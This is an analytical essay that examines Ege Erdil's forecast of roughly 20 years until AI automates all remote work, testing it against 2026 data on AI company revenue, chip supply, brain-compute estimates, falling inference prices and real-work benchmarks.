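Anthropic's yearly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026), its quarterly figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and its run rate from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, Reuters says it couldn't immediately verify the November figure.

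OpenAI's reported run rate had been corrected only weeks earlier, from about $70 billion in September reports to close to $50 billion in documents for investors. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships and was meant to make comparison with Anthropic easier. The two companies count revenue differently, so adding their figures together gives a rough total at best.

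Subject to that warning, the two run rates add up to $131 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion would take slightly more than seven doublings, about as many as Nvidia needed in late 2024. But the developers' revenue is growing much faster. In the third quarter of 2026 their combined revenue rose by nearly half, a pace that doubles it every five or six months. If that pace continued, they would reach the threshold in early 2030. If growth instead slowed by 30% with each doubling, they would reach it in 2039, very close to the new date from Nvidia's revenue.

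However, the starting pace is probably too fast. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. In dollars, its quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion, so growth was briefly slower than linear. Growth recovered in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October and November after a disappointing model release, and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth could decline (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

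These figures are too erratic to establish a rate of slowdown, but they show that AI revenue as a whole has not grown linearly since 2023.

### Spending on chips and the value of the work

One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than the value AI produces. The commenter also wanted evidence that recent AI was automating any work, and had found very little.

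The objection is strong over short periods. Nvidia sold $116 billion of products in a quarter when OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion. Many of Nvidia's chips go to other customers, and buyers are preparing for future demand, but some of the spending could turn out to be a mistake. The money is also partly circular. Nvidia was among the investors in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, and Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to obtaining Nvidia's chips. Over 20 years, though, buyers can't keep spending more on chips than AI earns them, so chip sales and AI revenue should eventually move together.

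Chip sales and AI revenue needn't reach the same threshold. If AI did all remote work, customers' payments would have to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit as well as chips, so only part of the money would reach chipmakers. If half of it did, the threshold for chip sales would be $10 trillion, which Erdil's original curve would reach nine years earlier, as shown above. The objection is therefore a reason to rely less on Nvidia's revenue as a guide, but it doesn't clearly favour later dates.

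The same commenter argued that extrapolating a trend without explaining it is only guessing. A reply on the forum attributed the trend to chip manufacturers switching from other customers to AI companies. The reply predicted that very fast growth in AI computing would end between 2027 and 2033, and that the chance of AGI soon afterwards would then fall.

Nvidia's accounts give this some support. Data centres already provide 93% of its revenue, so it has little other business left to shift towards them. Further growth has to come from new factories, higher prices or production capacity that other chip companies now use. But Nvidia is evidently preparing for more growth, since its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters.

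### Ability before revenue

Erdil's calculation estimates when people will pay for AI's work, but AI could be able to do that work years earlier. His best defence against this objection is that measures of ability, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, have no agreed end point.

How much the objection matters depends on how quickly customers adopt a capable system. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months, and its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. At least for software work, large revenue can follow new abilities within months. That makes a ten-year gap between ability and revenue less likely, but it also makes smooth curves less trustworthy. If developers released a system that could do most office jobs, revenue could jump well above all three of Erdil's curves.

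### Falling prices

The $20 trillion threshold assumes that AI earns what human workers earn now. If competition cut the price of that work to a tenth of current wages, AI could do all of it for $2 trillion a year. Erdil's preferred curve would reach that level in a little over seven years from October 2024, instead of 28. From October 2026, it would take less than three years.

This is probably the most damaging objection to the threshold, because the cost of having AI do a given job has been falling several-fold a year. OpenAI has already cut its prices aggressively to win customers.

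Erdil would presumably answer that AI will be expensive when it first takes over the harder jobs, since it will need at least as much computation as the people who do them. Demand for work also grows as the work gets cheaper. If the price of legal advice falls by 90%, a company may buy five times as much, so its spending falls only by half. But neither reply justifies the $20 trillion figure. AI revenue could stay far below the old wage bill even after full automation. It could also pass the old wage bill while people still did many remote jobs, if customers used AI mainly for work that nobody had previously paid for.

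### One industry as evidence

Erdil mentions past examples of fast-growing industries that slowed down, but he describes only the internet. Any industry that doubles each year has to slow down before it outgrows the world economy, so the internet's slowdown is weak evidence of how large AI will be when its own growth slows.

By his own account, the internet's growth also stayed very fast for ten doublings and then dropped by about 90%, rather than falling by 30% with each doubling as it does in his curve. If AI did the same, each doubling after the drop would take about ten years. The threshold would be more than four decades away if the drop came at $1 trillion a year, but only one decade away if it came at $10 trillion. The comparison therefore supports wide uncertainty better than it supports any particular median.

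Erdil accepts one reason to expect AI to differ from the internet. Internet companies mostly sold advertising, goods and services to people whose incomes grew slowly. AI that replaced workers across many occupations would itself increase output, and its owners could reinvest the proceeds in more chips. Erdil thinks this process will eventually prevent AI from stalling as the internet did, but he doesn't expect it to begin until AI has automated much of the economy. His forecast therefore depends on how far AI revenue can grow before then.

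## How much computing power would it take to do all remote work?

Erdil's second argument for 20 years is based on computing power. He expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people they replace. If so, AI can't take over the work until the world has enough chips to supply that much compute.

### From brains to dollars

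He assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, about as much as one H100, so 8 billion people have a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, which is equivalent to 4 million brains, or 1/2,000 of humanity's total.

To estimate the supply of chips in 20 years, Erdil continues the trend in computation per dollar until it reaches about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. He doesn't show the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. An H100 that costs $40,000 and runs at full speed for two years does about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and 20 years of improvement at 30% a year would multiply that by 190. He then supposes that the world spends $10 trillion a year on data-centre compute:

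10^13 dollars × 3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar = 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year, or about 10^26 FLOP/s

This is roughly 12 times the total for all human brains. Erdil considers it a good default date for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance, because $10 trillion is a huge sum and nobody knows whether AI will use computation more efficiently than the brain or less.

The margin of 12 matters a lot because even $1 trillion a year, close to what the world already spends on AI chips and data centres, gives 10^25 FLOP/s by the same formula, slightly more than all human brains combined. If spending rose quickly to $10 trillion, chips would match all human brains in about 2036. The calculation therefore supports a wait of 20 years only if AI needs several times as much computation as the brain, or if spending hardly grows.

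### Counting the chips

Erdil's starting figure holds up well. The quarterly sales estimates from Epoch AI add up to more than 4 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia by the end of 2024, or just over 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. (Erdil counts 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed. The choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips.)

But Nvidia is only part of the supply. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by all the large chip designers at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Together, those chips can perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which matches 20 million human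 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

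AI 2027's supplement, *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures, continued at 2.5-fold a year, give 125 million by then. The supply of chips therefore does not explain why the early forecasts differ from Erdil's.

### When would chips match brains?

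The threshold is lower for remote workers. Erdil puts the wage bill for remote work at $20 trillion, about a third of what the world pays all its workers. A third of the 3.6 billion people in the labour force would be 1.2 billion remote workers, but the true number is probably smaller because jobs that people can do from home tend to pay better than average.

The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The "trend" columns assume the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column instead assumes that spending stays at $1 trillion a year, that this buys 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and that computing power per dollar then grows 30% a year.

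| FLOP/s per brain | All people, trend | 1.2 billion remote workers, trend | All people, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2027 | Already passed | 2027 |
| 10^14 | 2030 | 2027 | 2033 |
| 10^15 (Erdil) | 2032 | 2030 | 2042 |
| 10^16 | 2035 | 2032 | 2051 |
| 10^17 | 2037 | 2035 | 2059 |

If computing power keeps growing on trend, making the estimate of the brain's computing power ten times higher or lower moves the date by only two and a half years, compared with about nine years if spending stays flat.

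People also work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while chips can run all the time. If AI has to match remote workers' brains only while they are at work, the threshold falls to 270 million H100-equivalents, which the trend reaches in late 2028.

Other corrections delay the dates, but not by much. Chips take time to install, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were probably running at the end of 2025, which adds three to seven months. Many of them also do other work, such as choosing advertisements and posts at Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the running chips, and counting only that share would delay the dates by about two years. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, uses the same doubling time but starts from about 20 million chips in August 2026, which would delay the dates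 by about eight months.

Peak speed is also a poor measure of how much work chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares chips by how many agents they could serve at once, taking into account memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the stock of chips grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes the study's caution that Nvidia's GB300 handled only about half of the calculated load in a test with a real model. It adds that much of the increase came from a single change of chip generation, which made each processor about eight times as good at this kind of work. The next change should bring only a 2.2-fold improvement.

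### Who would pay for the trend?

To match all human brains in mid-2032, the world would have to buy about 4.8 billion H100-equivalents in the preceding twelve months, 145 times as many as in 2026. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, this would cost about $34 trillion, or almost a third of today's world output. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an August 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the rate has been 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost would be about $16 trillion.

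Neither sum seems possible without the kind of growth that full automation is supposed to produce. Epoch AI similarly thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that their growth will then slow unless AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

Remote work alone is a much smaller target. Reaching 1.2 billion brains' worth of computation in 2030 would take about $5 to $9 trillion of spending that year, which is within Erdil's budget of $10 trillion. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and at that pace $1 trillion in 2026 would grow to more than $6 trillion by mid-2030. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, the target would be reached in 2035. So if one brain's worth of computation per worker is enough, chips will probably stop being the obstacle to automating remote work in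 the first half of the 2030s, at least ten years before Erdil's median.

### What the brain estimate means

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating this computing power and consulted more than 30 experts. One method, which counts the signals that neurons send each other and the computation needed to reproduce them, gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. Much less might also be enough, so 10^15 isn't quite a central estimate of what a brain needs.

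A few people put the figure far higher. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a blog post that estimates 10^21 FLOP/s and concludes that matching the brain is impossible this century. The commentary disputes this and treats how much computing power brain-like algorithms need as an open question. Raising the threshold a million-fold would add 15 years, even if the 2.5-fold annual trend could somehow continue.

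All these estimates concern the brain, and Erdil also has to assume that AI will be no more efficient than the brain when it first automates remote work. Part of Erdil's reasoning is that AI models still need far more examples than people do to learn something. But this concerns training, and a model that learns slowly could still need little computing power to run. GATE sets the requirement higher, at about 32 times Erdil's figure for a worker on the hardest task.

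### The shrinking advantage

Erdil's better evidence is that computers' speed advantage over people varies widely by task. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agentic work such as that of Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. Erdil explains this by Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks easy for humans are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Evolution never adapted the brain to long division, so machines easily beat people at it. Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks that the brain does well.

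The pattern seems real, but part of it could be explained by how long engineers have had to improve each system. They have been speeding up computer arithmetic since the 1940s, while Deep Research was less than three months old when he wrote. The differences in speed between the three tasks also may not reflect differences in computation, because a faster system may use more chips.

The example model from earlier, which has 100 billion parameters and needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, allows a rough comparison with the brain. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The model would have to process 18 million tokens to use as much computation, far more than most hour-long tasks require. But if the model were ten times larger and its chips achieved only a tenth of their peak speed, the figure would fall to 180,000 tokens, which an agent that reads many documents and works through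 several attempts could easily exceed. Today's agents may therefore use more or less computation than the brain, depending on the model and the job, so Erdil's assumption is a reasonable starting point, though probably not a minimum.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil's other evidence comes from the AI industry's revenue. In early 2025, he put the world's AI compute in the low millions of H100-equivalents and the industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars, or about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. This is close to world output per person. He also estimates that one H100 matches the computing power of one human brain, so AI seemed to be about as productive per unit of computation as the average person. He adds that revenue per H100-equivalent had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously.

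The level is doubtful because Epoch AI's later figures imply about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and $10,000 of revenue for each would have totaled almost $70 billion.

A more basic problem is that revenue per chip may be a poor measure of productivity. A $40,000 chip that lasts four years costs $10,000 a year, before electricity. If AI companies compete on price, their revenue per chip will stay somewhere near that cost however valuable the chip's work is, and customers will keep the rest of the benefit. Revenue per chip should therefore stay flat even if chips start doing more valuable work.

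No sound figure exists for the whole industry in 2026, partly because nobody can separate out what AI earns for Google and Meta. But a rough update is possible using the two leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at 1 million or more, and an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's electrical capacity suggests about 1.25 million. The later rows below assume that both companies' compute has since grown fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected.

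| Company and date | Revenue run rate | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2026 | $9 billion | 1.0–1.25 million | $7,000–9,000 |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 3.2–4.0 million (projected) | $20,000–26,000 |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 6.1 million (projected) | $8,000 |

Anthropic's figure roughly tripled in ten months. Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated the whole economy, and said a fall by the end of the decade wouldn't surprise him. OpenAI's figure still fits his view, and the combined figure for the two companies is $13,000 or $14,000. Some of Anthropic's rise probably reflects scarcity. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. The compute figures also leave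 out the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run these models for their own customers, which might add a quarter to the compute total.

### Copies and expensive workers

Erdil raises two objections to his own argument. First, a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, while every human worker needs years of education. Second, companies would use scarce chips to replace their most productive workers first. Average pay worldwide is about $17,000 a year, so using one brain's worth of computation to replace someone paid $170,000 would bring in ten times as much as using it to replace an average worker.

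He accepts that both advantages will matter in the long run, but replies that they already exist and that AI still doesn't earn much more than humans per unit of computation.

That reply works better against the first advantage than the second. Developers have been running many copies of one model for years, so any benefit should be visible by now, at least if revenue measures it. But they cannot yet replace highly paid professionals outright, because current systems do only parts of those jobs. Revenue per chip in 2025 therefore doesn't reflect the effect of replacing them. Anthropic's jump in 2026, which came largely from programming, is a hint that the effect might be large.

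### What happens to the price of a task?

Even if AI needs more computation than a person at first, that may not last long. Published estimates of how fast prices fall differ by more than a factor of 20, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate tracks | Yearly fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, mid-tier models | 1.6-fold | Du |
| Price per token, economy models | 1.9-fold | Du |
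| Cost of a correct answer, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.2-fold | Cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of a correct answer, MATH 500 (easier mathematics) | 24.5-fold | Cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price per token for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold | Epoch AI |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the slowest price declines. It tracks list prices within each market tier and finds that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The models in each tier also improve, so customers gain more than the price declines alone.

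The fastest estimated decline in price comes from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold per year, depending on the performance level. The steepest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last. Price per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model with a low price per token may need many more tokens to give the same answer.

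The cost of a correct answer avoids that problem because it includes every token and the price of failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that applied this measure to two tests, and the results still differ almost eightfold. Costs fell much faster on the easier test, which small, cheap models can learn to pass. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given job falls five- to tenfold each year, which is between the study's two results.

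If the price of having AI do a task fell fivefold a year while chips improved by 30% a year, better software and smaller models would be cutting the computation the task needs almost fourfold a year. A job that took ten times as much computation as a human brain when AI first managed it would then take less than the brain within two years. The tenfold margin in Erdil's calculation would therefore add about two years of waiting instead of nine. That holds only if office jobs get cheaper as quickly as benchmark questions do, and none of the measurements in the table tracks the cost of a whole job.

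## Does full automation need broad and messy skills?

Most of the tests that AI systems have mastered consist of short, clearly stated problems, unlike most remote jobs. Software engineers usually get vague instructions and need to know their company well to interpret them, as Erdil points out in the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, an interview from early 2025. They also have to plan over weeks, change the plan when something breaks and work out what a customer really wants. Erdil claims that AI could become excellent at the coding and reasoning in such jobs and still be unable to do the jobs.

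On the Epoch podcast, Erdil and Barnett said that models at the time often knew what to do but couldn't do it. Anthropic's Claude had been trained on many walkthroughs of the video game Pokémon Red and could have advised a stuck player, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. When Barnett tried routine tasks with Operator, an OpenAI system that controls a web browser, it read the same content again and again. Models also struggled with long documents. Erdil thought they began to lose track after a few tens of thousands of tokens, although developers advertised limits of 200,000. The usual tests didn't detect this because they mostly measured whether a model could find one fact in a long text.

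A bottleneck like this can cancel much of the benefit of speeding up one skill. Suppose writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week, and AI makes it five times faster but doesn't speed up anything else. The same work then takes 68% as long as before, so output rises by 47%. Even if writing code took no time at all, output would rise by only 67%.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving. He reasoned that evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was new. *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops this explanation into a theory of which tasks will be hard for AI.

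He starts with how little information people inherit. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. The genome can therefore specify the brain's layout, how it learns and some instincts, but not what it knows. People have to learn the rest in one lifetime.

Leading AI models already use at least as much computation in training as a brain does in its first 30 years, and far more data. Erdil reasons that if they are still worse than people at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. He expects to find such algorithms for skills that have been under strong selection for a long time, such as seeing and moving. Communication is also old, but selection for it was weaker, because being good at it helps an animal little while the rest of its species is bad at it.

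Erdil also proposes recognising these skills by how much people differ in them. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computation to go from the level of a middling club chess player to that of the world champion, whereas running speeds differ far less between people. Large differences suggest that evolution never refined the skill, so AI should reach human level sooner. He treats this as one signal among several and allows that plentiful training data can also make a task easier for AI.

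Office jobs need little dexterity, so the argument applies to remote work only if agency and planning are also old, heavily optimised skills. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Erdil suggests that understanding long contexts does draw on older abilities. That seems reasonable for pursuing a goal through a changing day, as hunting animals do, but less so for managing a six-month project through emails and spreadsheets. People also differ a lot in how well they plan, so his own test would put planning among the easier skills. His pessimism about office work therefore seems to depend more on how badly models did it in 2025 than on evolution.

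### Which jobs should go first?

In a 2024 essay, Erdil expects AI to automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management early. He expects managers to keep their posts for legal and social reasons while AI does more of their work. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. Working in person doesn't by itself protect a job, because some in-person jobs, such as teaching and pharmacy, rarely need unusual dexterity.

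A few months later he added a distinction that matters more for remote work. AI should take over self-contained tasks that a company could hand to a contractor for two days before it takes over tasks that depend on months of familiarity with the company. By this rule, customer support should be automated early because each call is short and often follows a script, even though evolution probably prepared people better for conversation than for mathematics.

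The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the underlying paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay published by AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has tested it on a proper sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting. If they consider only tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites, whatever the relationship is across all tasks.

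This is a good objection to the popular saying, but Erdil's theory is more careful. He thinks human and machine difficulty are related, and tries to explain when they diverge. But nobody seems to have tested his theory on a representative set of tasks either. Narayanan's example of computer vision is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to predict dates. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when graphics chips made it possible to use ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s. Erdil could say that vision came decades after arithmetic, as his theory predicts, but the theory didn't predict when the breakthrough would happen.

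Narayanan is no more optimistic than Erdil about AI doing open-ended work. He suspects the obstacle is getting feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

### Building offices for AI to practise in

Mechanize's founders also blame training, but they think money and effort can fix it. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued that reinforcement learning produced narrow skills because the practice material was narrow. They wrote that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, even with enough chips. They thought AI agents in 2025 were in the same position.

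They propose recording professionals at work, training a model to imitate them, and then letting it practise in simulated workplaces. The imitation has to come first because a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. Mechanize, which sells collections of these practice tasks to AI developers, compares each one to a take-home assessment. A prompt describes the job, the model gets time and space to do it, and a grader scores the result.

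The simulated workplaces of 2025 were crude. The founders ask readers to imagine learning software engineering without internet access, using a version of Slack without search, and never working with more than two people at once. Grading was a harder problem. A program can check whether new code passes existing tests, but it is harder to check whether the code will be difficult to maintain in two years or does what a customer with a vague idea wanted. The founders expect richer environments to produce general skills, as larger text collections did for language, and eventually models that can learn on the job.

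Practice of this kind does help with the tasks it covers. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from August 2025, describes a training method that raised an open model with 72 billion parameters from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. But the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The mathematics-trained models that Cheng and colleagues studied improved much less reliably outside mathematics, and Mechanize needs to know whether skills transfer between occupations.

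Erdil had also suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that the most useful data might be workers' thoughts, which screen recordings wouldn't capture. He noted that training on published research papers hadn't taught models to reason.

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* challenges the idea that performance will jump once companies get good environments. One reason for doubt is that developers have been buying better environments all along, so the existing trend already includes some of the benefit. Buyers seem to value these environments. In August 2026, Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire key staff for more than $1.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup*, which cites Business Insider. The founders therefore also had a large financial stake in their diagnosis.

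The diagnosis doesn't fit well with a 20-year median. If AI mostly lacks practice material, companies can pay people to make it, and a few years might be enough for many occupations. AI may need far more computation or a scientific advance if the problem is instead that evolution gave humans better algorithms.

### Tests on real work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests that are closer to paid work than most benchmarks are.

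| Test | Tasks | Average human time | How graders score it | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People compare it with the freelancer's work | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | AI checks it against a list of facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% |

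GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval's tasks. The Remote Labor Index is much harder for AI, partly because it asks for animations, floor plans and 3D models instead of documents. Its projects come from the freelance platform Upwork, and clients paid an average of about $600 for each. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety.

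Scores on this index have risen fast. The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

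Some of the rise came from better test conditions. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. But Opus 4.5 had earlier scored only about 4% even with more time and better software, so most of the later improvement probably came from better models.

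The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human graders with an AI system, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, malformed block. To notice this, a grader has to open the model in the right program and look around, and AI systems were still poor at that. This supports Erdil's view that using a computer competently is a separate obstacle from reasoning.

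The index gives less support to the idea that longer jobs are harder for AI systems, which succeeded about as often on projects that took people many hours as on short ones. However, each project comes with all the information needed to complete it, and the long ones take more time mainly because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. A 60-hour animation requires more patience than a 10-hour one, but no more knowledge of how the client's company works.

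### Contractor work and employee work

Brand and Burnham point out that all three tests give the AI system one fixed set of instructions and grade its output. Nobody answers its questions, changes the request or raises conflicting commitments along the way. APEX-Agents is somewhat messier because it hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham conclude that if AI systems scored perfectly, workers would mostly delegate tasks and check the results, as programmers were already starting to do, but would not be replaced.

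These tests therefore measure the contractor-style work that Erdil expected AI to take over first. A score of 41% is a sign of very fast progress, but it is consistent with the order he predicted.

Epoch AI's staff have better tested the harder part of his claim by trying AI on their own work. Anson Ho had earlier given AI his tasks, and it failed every one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on a set of the institute's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard applied to people. The systems had to find the relevant context and use the right tools. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability,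 and none met the standard for an employee.

Work that meets 65% of the criteria could be almost finished or almost useless, depending on what is missing. The tasks also come from a single small research institute, whose staff set the standard and know exactly what they want. Even so, it's notable that Fable 5.2 fell short on these tasks despite more than doubling its predecessor's score on freelance projects.

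Computer use seems to have improved a great deal since Barnett's trouble with Operator. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that it leads the field. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and that the time taken fell from 75 minutes to 40. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, speed is improving along with accuracy, which is unexpected given Erdil's picture of agents getting ever slower.

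Evidence from the freelance market is still hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. So clients who want AI in their projects are still paying people quite a lot. This doesn't show whether total freelance work has grown or shrunk, and both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work.

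### How well did the predicted order hold up?

Erdil was right that AI would become good at mathematics early. In 2025 he forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and OpenAI claims 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the test's hardest tier. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers, so they test only the abstract reasoning in a researcher's job, but that is the part he expected AI to do well early.

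His forecast for art also looks fairly good. Welingelichte Kringen reports that Scale AI lists logos, advertisements and sound effects among the freelance work that AI does best, along with written reports and organising data. AI fails most often on projects with many parts that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

Transcribing music, which AI still couldn't do well in July, is a harder case for the theory. Most people can't do it at all and a few do it easily, so by Erdil's test of human differences, AI should have mastered it early. But it depends on hearing, which evolved long ago, so by his evolutionary test, AI should master it late. If the theory can explain either result, it isn't much use for predicting which will happen.

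The evidence on software engineering also seems to conflict. The Center for AI Safety names coding among the jobs that AI finishes in minutes, while Scale AI lists programming projects among AI's weaknesses. Both can be true if AI writes code quickly but often fails to deliver a complete product that a client would accept. Erdil and colleagues expected something like this. They compare AI coding tools to compilers, which write nearly all machine code but haven't put programmers out of work, and predict that engineers will spend more time on planning, testing and coordination. They think software engineering may be one of the first office jobs to be heavily automated and one of the last to disappear entirely.

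### The case that these skills will come quickly

One reason for optimism is that AI improves at many tasks together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI masters a few tasks suddenly or gets gradually better at most of them. They collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations, and found mainly gradual, broad improvement. If general training improves performance on all tasks, developers don't need to build a simulated office for each profession. But the study covered only tasks that language models could attempt in text, which excludes much of the computer use and coordination in dispute here.

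Small gains in reliability can also have large effects on long jobs. If a project has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole project 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the project 82% of the time. An agent that fails most long projects may therefore be close to useful, which may partly explain why scores on freelance projects rose quickly after months near zero.

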